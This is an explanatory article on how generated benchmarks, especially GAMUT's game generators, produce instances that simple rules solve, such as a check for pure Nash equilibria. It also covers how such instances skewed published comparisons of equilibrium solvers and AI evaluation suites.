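# Trivially solvable instances in generated benchmarks, from GAMUT's games to AI evaluation suites

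## Benchmark generators and what makes an instance trivial

A benchmark is a set of test problems on which researchers compare algorithms or AI systems. Some benchmarks are fixed lists that people wrote or collected. Others come from a generator, a program that produces random problems, called instances, from chosen settings. Computer scientists have long tested algorithms on generated instances, and developers of language models now use generators for both training and testing.

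A simple rule can solve some randomly generated problems without any of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Game theory has a well-documented example. *Run the GAMUT* (Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues, 2004) presented GAMUT, a library of 35 game generators for testing programs that compute equilibria. Many of the games GAMUT generates have an equilibrium that a very simple check finds.

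### Settings in, instances out

Reasoning Gym is a Python library that generates problems for language models. The user gives a task name (leg counting), a number of items (10) and a random seed (42). The seed fixes every random choice, so the same call always gives the same items. This call returns ten questions, each with its answer and a record of how the generator built it. One question is how many legs a sea slug and a deer have in total, and the stored answer is 4. The library also supplies a checker, a function that scores a proposed answer. A Rubik's Cube has many correct solutions, so the checker for that task has to test whether the proposed solution works instead of comparing it with a stored answer.

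Game generators have the same structure. QuantEcon's *Game Generators*, the documentation of a software package for economists, describes a function that returns one game. Its inputs are a source of random numbers, the number of actions for each player and a covariance ρ, which sets how closely the players' payoffs move together.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an environment as a triple (I, P, R), where I is a text template, P a problem generator and R a checker. At difficulty level d, the generator draws parameters p (for a sorting task, the length and elements of the array) from a distribution P_d and fills in the template with them. The program defines P_d only implicitly, and its author may never have checked what share of the draws is easy.

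Much therefore depends on the default settings, meaning the parameter values, or the rule for drawing them at random, that apply when the user doesn't specify any. GAMUT draws payoffs from the range −100 to 100 by default, according to *Generating games with GAMUT*, a tutorial for the game-theory software package Gambit. Gambit's function for calling GAMUT makes the parameters optional, so users can generate games from some classes by giving only the class name.

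*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) lists three advantages of generated items, which are unlimited supply, adjustable difficulty, and freedom from memorised answers, since no two instances are identical. The claim that no two are identical is too strong for some of its own settings. Its prime factorisation task draws a number between 2 and 1,000 by default, which allows 999 different questions, so any longer list must contain repeats. Some suites also give up some of these advantages on purpose. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generated test of reasoning from defeasible arguments, includes a frozen set of 1,440 instances so that others can reproduce the reported scores, and keeps this set separate from the instances its generator makes for training.

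A score on a generated benchmark is an average over the distribution of instances that the generator's settings define. Suppose a shortcut solves a share t of the instances, and a solver that has the shortcut gets a fraction a of the other instances right. Its expected score is t + (1 − t)a. With t = 0.6, two such solvers with a = 0.2 and a = 0.5 score 68% and 80%, so a 30-point difference in accuracy on the other instances becomes a 12-point difference in score. A solver without the shortcut that gets half of both kinds of instances right scores 50%, which is below both of them.

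Real scores change a great deal with the distribution of instances. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched their generators from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, dropped by 33.8% on graph problems and 71.9% on code. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger change for the neural solver LEHD on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. LEHD had a gap of 0.72% on a standard benchmark. On the paper's own collection, taken from competitions and public archives, the gap was 10% on the easy instances and 77% on the hard ones. The paper attributes much of the increase to a mismatch between training and test data, so the figures don't prove that the standard benchmark was trivial, but they do suggest that the 0.72% depends on the benchmark as well as the solver.

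### Hard or trivial for which solver

Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, start from the observation that in theory no single instance is hard, because for any one instance there is a program that stores the answer and returns it at once. Their measure of hardness therefore always names a solver: it is the processor time that a solver S spends on solving an instance I, with all timings taken on the same machine. For a portfolio of solvers S₁, …, S_k the hardness is

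min over i of time(Sᵢ, I),

the time of the fastest member. A single fast solver in the portfolio is enough to make an instance easy.

Defining an instance's hardness as the shortest runtime of any solver in a portfolio has large effects. In one of their measurements, the solver MiniSat ran for 60 seconds without refuting a logical formula stating that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no two sharing. A second solver, which detects symmetries in a preprocessing step, refuted it in 0.009 seconds. That time is the formula's hardness for any portfolio where this solver is the fastest on it.

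The program with the stored answer is also a problem for any definition of triviality, because every instance would be trivial if storing its answer counted as a rule that takes little computation. The rule therefore has to exist before anyone sees the instance, and someone has to name it. A trivial heuristic is a fixed rule that takes little computation and does not use the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and a trivial instance is one that a named trivial heuristic solves.

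For example, returning the number unchanged in the factorisation task requires no factoring, but is correct whenever the number is prime. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so if the generator draws evenly from its default range, this rule answers about 17% of the questions correctly. On the hard setting, which runs from 1,000 to 5,000, it still answers about one in eight correctly.

Some generator designers run this sort of test themselves. *A Benchmark Generator of Realistic Logistic Transport Networks with Nonlinear Edge Costs* (2026) includes a rule that solves the transport problem as if fractions of a vehicle were allowed, then rounds every vehicle count up. The fractional solution gives a lower bound on the cost. The rounded plan costs 1.23 times this bound on networks of 10 nodes and 5.6 times on networks of 150 nodes. On the smaller networks, the plan therefore costs at most 23% more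 than the best possible one. The ratio for the larger networks is less informative, because either a bad rule or a loose bound could explain it.

Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, went further and designed their instances to be hard for a greedy solver. The task is to choose a set of items under constraints, and a greedy solver would take the items with the highest individual value first. The researchers made the interactions between pairs of items much larger than the individual values, so greedy choices tend to lead away from the best set.

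### Other things that "easy" can mean

An instance can be nontrivial even when a fast algorithm for it is known. Sorting an array is a legitimate task in the suite of Zeng and colleagues because the model may not run programs, so the task tests whether it can carry out the algorithm itself. Feng and colleagues use "easy" for problems that were once challenging but that the best existing solvers now handle, often to within 1% of the optimum in an hour. An hour of a specialised solver's time is far more computation than a quick rule needs, so "easy" in this sense does not mean trivial.

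"Easy" can also mean that current systems already succeed, a judgment that depends on when it is made. Zeng and colleagues raise the difficulty level whenever the model they are training solves 90% of the problems at the current top level, since it learns nothing more from problems it always solves. Solver competitions have a similar practice. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), an evaluation of programs that decide formulas with "for all" and "there exists", excluded every formula that all the tested solvers finished in under a second. A filter like this keeps any formula that is slow for at least one tested solver. It would keep the pigeonhole formula because MiniSat is slow on it, even though another solver finishes almost at once.

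Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. In the Steiner tree problem, where the task is to connect chosen points of a network with the smallest total edge weight, Feng and colleagues' hard instances have 64 to 4,096 nodes, while their easy ones have 7,565 to 71,184. Fravel and colleagues found a 20-city travelling salesman instance that took the standard exact solver longer to solve than a classic 229-city instance.

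This matters for difficulty parameters, such as size or depth, which are meant to make instances harder. Zeng and colleagues design theirs so that every problem at a lower level reduces to some problem at a higher level. For example, anyone who can sort any array of N + 1 numbers can sort any array of N. This guarantees that anyone who can solve every problem at one level can solve every problem at the levels below it, but a typical random instance can stay easy while the worst case gets harder. Difficulty labels can also mislead more directly. In the 4×4 Sudoku task of Stojanovski and colleagues, the easy setting blanks 8 to 12 of the 16 cells and the hard setting blanks 6 to 10, so the hard puzzles tend to start with more cells filled in.

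A broken instance, unlike a trivial one, has no valid answer, like a Sudoku whose printed digits already contradict each other. Zeng and colleagues avoid such puzzles by starting from a complete grid and masking cells, which ensures that at least one solution exists. Some grids in the shortest-path task of Stojanovski and colleagues may have no route to the destination, but these instances are not broken, because "infeasible" is then the correct answer. Equilibrium problems on finite games cannot be broken in this sense, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium.

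### One game worked in full

The trivial heuristic in the GAMUT case is to check for a pure equilibrium. It can be explained with Chicken, a game with two players and two actions, using the payoffs in Gambit's tutorial, which were generated with GAMUT. Two drivers race towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. In each cell of the payoff matrix, the first number is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

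| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given the other player's action. If Player 2 swerves, Player 1 gets 2 from swerving and 4 from going straight, so going straight is the best response. If Player 2 goes straight, Player 1 gets 1 from swerving and 0 from going straight and crashing, so swerving is the best response. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Player 2.

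In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by switching alone. A pure equilibrium is one in which every player picks a single action with certainty, and finding one takes only comparisons. For each cell, ask whether Player 1's number is the largest in its column and Player 2's number the largest in its row:

- Both swerve (2, 2): Player 1 could get 4 in the same column, so the cell fails.
- Player 1 swerves, Player 2 goes straight (1, 4): 1 beats 0 in the column and 4 beats 2 in the row. This is an equilibrium.
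- Player 1 goes straight, Player 2 swerves (4, 1): an equilibrium, by the same comparisons with the roles reversed.
- Both go straight (0, 0): Player 1 could get 1 by swerving, so the cell fails.

Chicken has one more equilibrium, in mixed strategies, which the check cannot detect. A mixed strategy chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) gives the conditions for an equilibrium with a given support. Each player must be indifferent between all actions in their own support and must not strictly prefer any action outside it. Let q be the probability that Player 2 swerves. Player 1 then expects 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q from swerving and 4q from going straight. These are equal when q = 1/3. By symmetry, Player 1 also swerves with probability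 1/3, and each player's expected payoff is 4/3.

Numerical solvers often stop at an ε-equilibrium, an approximation in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy alone. If both drivers swerve with probability 0.35 instead of 1/3, each has an expected payoff of 1.3825 and could raise it to 1.4 by always going straight. The gain is 0.0175, so the pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.0175. Whether that gain is small depends on the payoff range. If the payoffs are rescaled from 0–4 to GAMUT's default of −100 to 100, the same strategies leave a gain of 0.875.

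The difference in computation between the pure check and a general search grows quickly with the number of actions. Nudelman and colleagues tested solvers on two-player games with 300 actions each. Such a game has 90,000 cells, which a computer can compare in a fraction of a second, but about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible pairs of supports. Good solvers examine only a tiny fraction of those pairs, but they still have to solve equations of the kind above, which the pure check avoids. A game with a pure equilibrium is therefore a trivial instance, relative to this check, in a benchmark of general equilibrium solvers. The same game is not necessarily trivial in a test of whether a language model can recognise a pure equilibrium, because the test measures the ability to make these comparisons.

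Some games have no pure equilibrium for the check to find. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is mixed. Gambit's tutorial shows two games from a single GAMUT generator with three actions per player. In the game drawn at covariance 0.8, the first equilibrium the solver returned was pure. In the game drawn at −0.5, it was mixed, with each player randomizing between two actions, though that game may have a pure equilibrium later in the solver's list. Two draws are also too few to show how often each result occurs. The remaining questions are which settings produce trivial instances, how many they produce, and how much those instances change the conclusions researchers draw from a benchmark.

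## Why GAMUT's generators produce games with easy equilibria

Some of GAMUT's classes guarantee a pure equilibrium by definition. Others have random payoffs, and a pure equilibrium often occurs by chance. The probability depends on the number of players and actions and, for one class, very strongly on the covariance ρ.

### How GAMUT was built

Nudelman and colleagues searched several hundred books and papers in computer science, economics, political science and other fields, and took 122 sets of games from more than a hundred of them. For 71 of these sets, they found a procedure that can produce any game in the set in finite time. 35 generators cover all 71, because one generator with suitable parameters can produce games from many sets. The remaining sets are too broad or are defined only implicitly. Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues (2004) give "games with a pure strategy NE" (Nash equilibrium)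 as an example of such a set in their conference slides, *Understanding Game-Theoretic Algorithms*.

A much simpler way to get test games is to fill a payoff table with random numbers. Nudelman and colleagues argue against relying on this method because, for every set of games they found in the literature, uniform random payoffs have probability zero of producing a member of the set. For example, in their definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other player gets S, with T > R > P > S and R > (S + T)/2. The table has eight entries but only four different values, and eight independent draws from a continuous range have probability zero of repeating a value.

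The argument is a little weaker than it sounds, because the "probability zero" comes partly from these exact equalities. If each player only has to rank the four outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, about one in 144 random 2×2 games qualifies. For larger games with more structure, though, random payoffs are a poor substitute.

GAMUT therefore collects games that researchers had found realistic or interesting, and nobody selected them for being hard to solve. This selection probably favours games with easy equilibria. Theorists often define a class of games because they can prove something about how to play them, and the existence of a pure equilibrium is a natural thing to prove.

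GAMUT also has a taxonomy that records which sets of games contain which others. For example, all dispersion games are congestion games, and all congestion games have pure equilibria. If a user requests a set that has no generator, GAMUT picks uniformly at random among its subsets that have one. A user can also request symmetric games with pure equilibria, which makes every instance trivial for the check for pure equilibria.

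The check for pure-strategy equilibria is fast on all of GAMUT's games because its first version covers only games whose full payoff table fits comfortably in a computer's memory. The check has to read the whole table, which would be infeasible for a game with hundreds of players, but an 18-player game with two actions each has only 262,144 profiles (a profile is one action for each player).

### Classes that guarantee a pure equilibrium

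In a congestion game, players choose among shared facilities, and the payoff from each facility depends only on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers each choose road A or road B. Each driver on A gets 10 if alone, 6 if two use it and 2 if all three do. On B the payoffs are 7, 4 and 1. If all three take A, each gets 2, and any one of them could get 7 by moving to B. Once one driver moves, the two on A get 6 each and would get only 4 on B, while the driver on B gets 7 and would get only 2 on A. Nobody gains by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium.

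Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that this always works. His proof gives each profile a total, to which each road contributes the payoff with one user, plus the payoff with two users, and so on up to its current number of users. The total is 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 when everyone takes A and 10 + 6 + 7 = 23 after the move, so it rises by 5, exactly what the moving driver gained. The same holds for any single switch, because the switch removes the payoff the driver gives up from one road's sum and adds the payoff the driver receives to the other's. Since there are finitely many profiles, one has the highest total, and no player can gain by leaving it.

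For some classes, a solver can find an equilibrium without reading the payoffs. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) gives the rules for two of them, in versions where all players receive the same payoff. In CoordinationGame, GAMUT draws the payoff from 0 to 100 if all players choose the same action and from −100 to 0 otherwise. In CollaborationGame, the payoff is 100 if all choose the same action and at most 99 otherwise. When all players choose the same action, no player can gain by switching alone, so "everyone plays action 1" is an equilibrium of every instance of both classes.

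The same fixed answer works for MajorityVoting with three or more voters, because one voter cannot overturn a unanimous vote. In the instance in Gambit's tutorial, everyone voting for candidate 1 is an equilibrium, even though Player 3 gets −6 if candidate 1 wins and 96 if candidate 2 wins.

Other classes can be solved by repeatedly removing dominated actions, meaning actions that some other action matches or beats whatever the other players do. In a common version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim an amount from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant also takes 2 from the other. Claiming 99 is never worse than claiming 100 and is sometimes better, so both travellers can discard 100. The same reasoning then removes every claim from 99 down to 3, leaving both to claim 2. This profile is a pure equilibrium of the original game,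 so the pure check also finds it. According to Nudelman and colleagues, removing dominated actions solves both the Traveler's Dilemma and the Minimum Effort Game in GAMUT. The solvers in Gambit did this before starting their main algorithm.

A few GAMUT classes never have a pure equilibrium, including Matching Pennies and Rock, Paper, Scissors. They are of little use for testing solvers because each comes in only one small size. *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets* (Benisch, Davis and Sandholm, 2014) leaves fixed-size games such as Chicken out of its experiments because they are trivial for a computer to solve.

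### Pure equilibria by chance

GAMUT's RandomGame draws every payoff independently from the same range. Take N players with m actions each. A profile is a pure equilibrium if every player's payoff there is the highest of the m payoffs that this player could get by changing action alone. Each of the m payoffs is equally likely to be the highest, so the condition holds for one player with probability 1/m. The comparisons for different players use different random numbers, so the probabilities multiply to m^(−N). There are m^N profiles, and the expected number of pure equilibria is

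m^N × m^(−N) = 1,

whatever the number of players and actions.

Some games have several pure equilibria and others have none, so the expected number does not give the share of games with at least one. For two players the share can be worked out exactly. Two pure equilibria cannot lie in the same column, because only one cell there holds Player 1's highest payoff, and for the same reason with Player 2 they cannot lie in the same row. Now choose k cells, no two in the same row or column. They are all equilibria with probability m^(−2k), and there are C(m,k)² × k! ways to choose them, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m. Adding and subtracting these cases in turn (the inclusion–exclusion rule) gives

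P(no pure equilibrium) = Σ (−1)^k × C(m,k)² × k! / m^(2k), for k from 0 to m.

As m grows, each term approaches (−1)^k / k! and the sum approaches 1/e, so the chance of at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The chance is somewhat higher in smaller games, at 79% with three actions per player and 67% with ten.

The limit is the same for more players. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) reports, from earlier work, that the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as either the number of players or the number of actions grows. About 37% of large random games therefore have no pure equilibrium, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, cite the same limit but call a pure equilibrium in such games "almost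 certain", which overstates a probability of about 63%.

The shape of the payoff distribution makes no difference, because the pure check uses only the order of the payoffs, but ties do matter. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) studies games with two actions per player in which payoffs can be equal. If two payoffs tie with probability α, the probability that a player gains nothing from a given switch is (1 + α)/2, and the expected number of pure equilibria rises from 1 to (1 + α)^N. GAMUT can round payoffs to whole numbers. Over the default range of −100 to 100, α is about 1/200, and an 18-player game has 1.09 pure equilibria on average. If payoffs took only five equally likely values, α would be 1/5 and the average would be about 27. Choosing a coarse payoff scale to make the tables readable can therefore make the games much easier.

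Random games without a pure equilibrium usually have a fairly simple mixed one. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) proved that, with probability 1 − O(1/log n), a two-player game with n actions per player and uniform or normally distributed payoffs has an equilibrium in which each player uses just two actions. Searching for one takes more work than checking for a pure equilibrium. With 300 actions each, there are about two billion ways to choose two actions per player, and each requires solving the indifference conditions. That is still far fewer than the 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible pairs of supports. The theorem doesn't give the share of such games at any particular size, because the constant in the O term is unspecified and the bound approaches 1 slowly as n grows.

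### What the covariance changes

So far the players' payoffs have been independent. GAMUT's CovariantGame instead draws each profile's payoffs from a joint normal distribution in which every pair of players has correlation ρ.

At ρ = 1 all players receive the same payoff, so the profile with the highest payoff in the table is a pure equilibrium. At ρ = 0 the chance of a pure equilibrium is the same as for RandomGame. With two players, ρ can go down to −1, where the game is zero-sum.

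The chance for a zero-sum game follows from a short calculation. Let Player 1 choose among m rows and Player 2 among n columns, and write down only Player 1's payoffs. A cell is a pure equilibrium, also called a saddle point, if its number is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. The row and column together contain m + n − 1 numbers. The m − 1 others in the column must all be smaller and the n − 1 others in the row must all be larger. Of the (m + n − 1)! equally likely orderings, (m − 1)!(n − 1)! satisfy this. Without ties a table has at most one saddle point, so the chances for its mn cells simply add up:

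P(saddle point) = mn × (m − 1)!(n − 1)! / (m + n − 1)! = m!n! / (m + n − 1)!

For a 10×10 game this is about 1 in 9,200. These are the chances of a pure equilibrium in a two-player game at the three values of ρ:

| Actions per player | ρ = −1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 79% | 100% |
| 5 | 4% | 72% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 67% | 100% |
| 300 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁴ % | 63% | 100% |

Between these values the chance changes monotonically with ρ, as Nudelman and colleagues report from work by Rinott and Scarsini. A cell of an m×m game can be a pure equilibrium only if both of its payoffs are about as high as the best of m draws. The tails of the normal distribution then imply that the expected number of pure equilibria varies roughly as m^(2ρ/(1+ρ)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent has the same sign as ρ, so in a large game the sign of ρ almost determines whether the pure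 check succeeds. At ρ = 0.9 the exponent is about 0.95, so large games have many pure equilibria. At ρ = −0.5 it is −2, so doubling the number of actions divides the expected number by about four.

The lowest possible ρ rises with the number of players. If each payoff has variance 1, the sum of all N payoffs has variance N + N(N − 1)ρ. A variance cannot be negative, so ρ must be at least −1/(N − 1). With six players the minimum is −0.2, because they cannot all be strongly opposed to one another. If a user draws ρ uniformly from the allowed interval, 1/N of the draws are negative on average, which is half with two players, one in six with six and one in eighteen with eighteen. Drawing ρ at random therefore produces mostly games with aligned interests once there are more than a few players.

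### What "default" means in GAMUT

GAMUT has no single default distribution of games. For each parameter of a generator, the programmer specifies a type, a range, a default value and a help text, which GAMUT uses to read the user's input. The user can set the parameter, leave it at its default or ask GAMUT to draw it at random from the range. When parameters are random, the range that defines valid input also determines which games the benchmark contains.

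For most classes other than the classic small games, the user can set the number of players, the number of actions and features of the payoffs. Gambit's function raises an error if GAMUT rejects the parameters. QuantEcon's *random* module uses the same covariance model but has no default for ρ, so users must choose how closely the players' interests align.

*Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) set the number of facilities in congestion games to 2 and ρ in covariant games to −0.5, then let GAMUT draw all other settings at random, as earlier experiments had done. Benisch and colleagues also took their settings from earlier papers. Researchers often copy the settings that matter from a previous paper so that their results are comparable. No published study seems to have measured how often GAMUT's default values alone lead to pure equilibria.

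### How many GAMUT games are easy

The broadest measurement comes from Benisch and colleagues' study of sets closed under rational behaviour (CURB). A set of actions, with at least one for each player, is CURB if no player who expects the others to stay inside the set has a best response outside it. The set of all actions in a game is always CURB. In Chicken, "Player 1 swerves, Player 2 goes straight" is a smaller CURB set, because each action is the only best response to the other. Any CURB set with one action per player is a pure equilibrium, so the size of a game's smallest CURB set indicates whether checking for pure equilibria would solve the game.

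Benisch and colleagues generated 1,000 two-player games from each of 24 GAMUT distributions, with 20 actions in total between the two players. In most games the smallest CURB set was either a single pure equilibrium or the entire game, with very few in between. Some generators produced the same extreme in all 1,000 games. Polymatrix games, whose payoffs are sums over smaller two-player games, were a partial exception, with many instances at a few specific intermediate sizes. The type of graph chosen for polymatrix and local-effect games did not affect the size of the smallest CURB set.

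They looked more closely at two further distributions, random games and covariant games at ρ = −0.5, with 3,000 games at each of two sizes. Most random games had a small smallest CURB set, often with one action per player, which fits the 67% calculated above for games with ten actions per player. The covariant games almost never had a small one. In random games, the smallest CURB set tends to be either small or nearly the whole game, and there is a plausible explanation. Without a pure equilibrium, a set has to include the best responses to every mixture of the actions already in it. Each added action allows new mixtures, whose best responses must also be included, and this process tends to add nearly every action.

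The two extremes do not correspond exactly to easy and hard. At the small extreme, the measurement misses some trivial games. A pure equilibrium is a CURB set by itself only if every player would strictly lose by switching, and unanimous voting fails this condition even though it passes the check for pure equilibria. At the other extreme, a game can be its own smallest CURB set and still have a simple equilibrium. Benisch and colleagues constructed a family of arbitrarily large games of this kind whose only equilibrium uses two actions per player.

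Two later studies found easy equilibria with other methods. In *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), Li, Huang and colleagues ran simple learning rules, in which players repeatedly adjust to past play, on nine GAMUT classes in three sizes. The rules reached pure equilibria in most cases. The hardest case was covariant games of size 1,000, where the researchers suspect no pure equilibrium existed. Černý and colleagues searched games from five classes for the pure profile with the smallest ε. They generated 30 instances for each setting, with up to six players and six actions, and each search took less than two seconds. Only RandomGraphicalGame, in which a player's payoff depends on neighbours in a graph, consistently produced games with nontrivial equilibria.

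"Consistently" probably does not mean "always" here. In a complete graph all players are neighbours, so if the payoffs are independent, the game is equivalent to a RandomGame and has a pure equilibrium about 63% of the time. CovariantGame did not consistently produce nontrivial equilibria, although it was the hardest class for Li and colleagues. The number of players may explain the difference. Their games had two players, which allows ρ to be strongly negative, but in a six-player game ρ cannot go below −0.2.

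## How easy games affected comparisons between equilibrium solvers

Researchers have mostly used GAMUT to compare the speed of equilibrium solvers. Some solvers look for a pure equilibrium first, while others can return a complicated mixed equilibrium even when a pure one exists. Because so many GAMUT games have a pure equilibrium, solvers that look for one first have a large advantage, and the published results don't always separate this advantage from how well the solvers handle the remaining games.

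### Support enumeration and Lemke–Howson

Once the supports are fixed, the equilibrium conditions of a two-player game are linear, and a linear programming solver either finds probabilities that satisfy them or reports that there are none. The hard part is choosing which supports to try, and the two-player algorithm of Porter and colleagues does this in five steps:

1. Choose a size for each player's support. Equal sizes come first, and among these the smaller ones, so the order begins with one action each, then two each, then three each.
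2. Choose a set S₁ of that size for Player 1.
3. Discard every action of Player 2 that is dominated given S₁, meaning that some other action pays Player 2 strictly more against every action in S₁.
4. If an action in S₁ is now dominated given Player 2's remaining actions, go back to step 2 and try another S₁.
5. Otherwise go through the possible supports S₂ among Player 2's remaining actions. For each one, check S₁ for dominated actions again and then solve the linear conditions. Stop at the first solution.

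The algorithm is complete: it always finds an equilibrium if it runs long enough, because it eventually tries every pair of support sizes and discards only actions that cannot belong to an equilibrium with the supports under consideration. When each player's support contains one action, the algorithm checks for pure equilibria.

The pruning in step 3 matters most when supports are small. Suppose S₁ has two actions and Player 2 has 300, with independent random payoffs. If Player 2's actions are ranked from best to worst against the first action in S₁, an action survives only if it does better against the second action in S₁ than every action ranked above it. The survivors are therefore the record highs in a random sequence, and their average number is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/300, or about 6.3. The algorithm has about 19 pairs of Player 2's actions to consider instead of 44,850.

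The competing solver in the two-player tests was the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, which moves from one corner point to another of the region that the equilibrium conditions define, much as the simplex method does in linear programming. The starting action determines the whole path, which ends at an equilibrium that may be mixed even if the game also has a pure one.

### The comparison on 300-action games

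Porter and colleagues drew 100 two-player games with 300 actions per player from each of 24 GAMUT distributions, and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. Support enumeration had a lower median running time than Lemke–Howson on every distribution they plotted.

Median runtime is not very informative here, as they pointed out. If a program that only checks for pure equilibria ran on 100 random games, it would solve about 63 of them, perhaps in a tenth of a second each, and never solve the other 37. Its median time would be a tenth of a second, so a program that solved all 100 games in ten seconds each would look a hundred times slower. Averaging over only the solved games would give the same misleading comparison.

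The share of games solved is more informative, and it also favoured support enumeration, which solved far more games than Lemke–Howson on several distributions. It solved fewer only on the location games, where it was six games behind. Some of the speed difference came from the software, because support enumeration used CPLEX, a fast commercial solver, while Lemke–Howson ran on slower numerical code. Porter and colleagues judged the effect of the software much too small to explain the gap.

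For the covariant games, Porter and colleagues sampled 300 values of ρ between −1 and 1 and generated a game for each. The running time of support enumeration rose sharply as ρ fell from 0 to −0.3, the range in which pure equilibria become rare. The average number of pure equilibria is approximately m^(2ρ/(1+ρ)), where m is the number of actions per player. With 300 actions, this gives one at ρ = 0, about 0.3 at ρ = −0.1 and fewer than 0.01 at ρ = −0.3.

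Lemke–Howson had a similar rise at values of ρ about 0.3 higher, which surprised them because it doesn't search for small supports. They also found that games with lower ρ have fewer equilibria, and that these equilibria tend to use about half of the actions. Having fewer equilibria may well make the search harder for any method.

Neither algorithm solved any games at ρ = −0.9. Porter and colleagues left this distribution out of their charts because there were no solved games whose times they could average. The lead "on every distribution" therefore excludes the hardest one.

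### Would a pure check have closed the gap?

Porter and colleagues plotted the share of games in each distribution that had a pure equilibrium. They acknowledged that their algorithms' success reflected the structure of the games as much as the techniques.

One argument was that these are the games researchers care about. This is a good argument if the user wants an equilibrium of a typical model from the literature, since they should certainly check for a pure equilibrium first. It is weaker for comparing how well algorithms search, because any solver can add that check with almost no extra computation.

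They also argued that adding a check for pure equilibria to the rival solvers would not have been enough to match support enumeration. The best evidence is their test on random games, with 20 games at each of ten sizes from 100 to 1,000 actions. Support enumeration solved all 200. About 37% of random games have no pure equilibrium, so roughly 74 of these required searching beyond pure strategies. Lemke–Howson timed out on some games with 100 actions and solved none with more than 600.

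So the algorithm's lead did not come only from games with pure equilibria. But random games without a pure equilibrium usually have an equilibrium in which each player uses two actions, and the algorithm tries those next. Its remaining advantage may therefore come largely from equilibria with small supports, which also result from how the games were drawn.

They also tried a version of Lemke–Howson that follows the paths from all starting actions at once, one step at a time, and stops as soon as any path reaches an equilibrium. This favours equilibria at the end of short paths. The modified version beat the standard one on most classes of games but still lost to support enumeration.

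The results for games with six players and five actions per player were less one-sided. The other solvers were simplicial subdivision, which follows a path through an increasingly fine grid of strategies, and the Govindan–Wilson method, which starts from a modified game with a known equilibrium and tracks that equilibrium back to the original game. Support enumeration had the lowest median running time on all 22 distributions, but it did not always solve the highest share of games. The covariance ρ had little effect on the running time of Govindan–Wilson. In some covariant games, Govindan–Wilson returned equilibria in which each player mixed three to five actions, although all of those games also had an equilibrium with at most two actions per player, which support enumeration found quickly.

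### Games built without pure equilibria

In 2005, Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer took a step towards comparing the solvers on games where the pure check fails. Their solver, a mixed-integer program, uses a yes-or-no variable for each action to require that the action either has probability zero or is a best response. On GAMUT games with 150 actions, it beat Lemke–Howson but lost clearly to support enumeration. They noted that most GAMUT games have equilibria with small supports, and constructed a family of games in which both players use about half of their actions in every equilibrium. When each player has 99 actions, the only equilibrium uses 50 per player. Without pruning, an algorithm that starts with small supports would have to try about 10⁵⁸ pairs of smaller, equal-sized supports before reaching the right pair.

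Fearnley, Igwe and Savani (2015), in *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games*, included this family in a much broader comparison. They used every GAMUT class whose generator still worked with more than 1,000 actions. Apart from random and covariant games, all of these classes had pure equilibria. They then added Sandholm's family and four others that generally have none:

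- In Blotto games, two players divide their soldiers among three or four hills, and whoever sends more soldiers to a hill wins it. Each player has their own values for the hills.
- In ranking games, each player pays for a level of effort and the higher score wins a prize.
- In tournament games, all payoffs are 0 or 1 and come from a random tournament, a set of nodes in which each pair has a winner.
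- In unit vector games, Player 1 gets 1 from exactly one row in each column and 0 from the others, while Player 2's payoffs are random.

They ran both algorithms for up to 15 minutes per game. The table averages their published percentages of games solved, weighting each class or setting equally. For new games that are not square, the columns refer to games with a similar number of payoffs.

| Games | Solver | 100 actions | 300 actions | 1,000 actions |
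|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GAMUT classes with pure equilibria | Support enumeration | over 99% | 100% | 95% |
| | Lemke–Howson | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Random games | Support enumeration | 88% | 80% | 56% |
| | Lemke–Howson | 100% | 73% | 17% |
| Covariant games, five values of ρ from −0.1 to −0.9 | Support enumeration | 18% | 17% | 5% |
| | Lemke–Howson | 100% | 16% | 1% |
| Ten settings of the new games | Support enumeration | 26% | 21% | 27% |
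| | Lemke–Howson | 74% | 58% | 53% |

Support enumeration did better than Lemke–Howson on the GAMUT classes with pure equilibria, but the order reversed on the new games. On ranking games and Sandholm's family, Lemke–Howson solved every instance at every size and support enumeration solved none. Anyone who had tested only on those GAMUT classes would have recommended support enumeration for games it did not solve.

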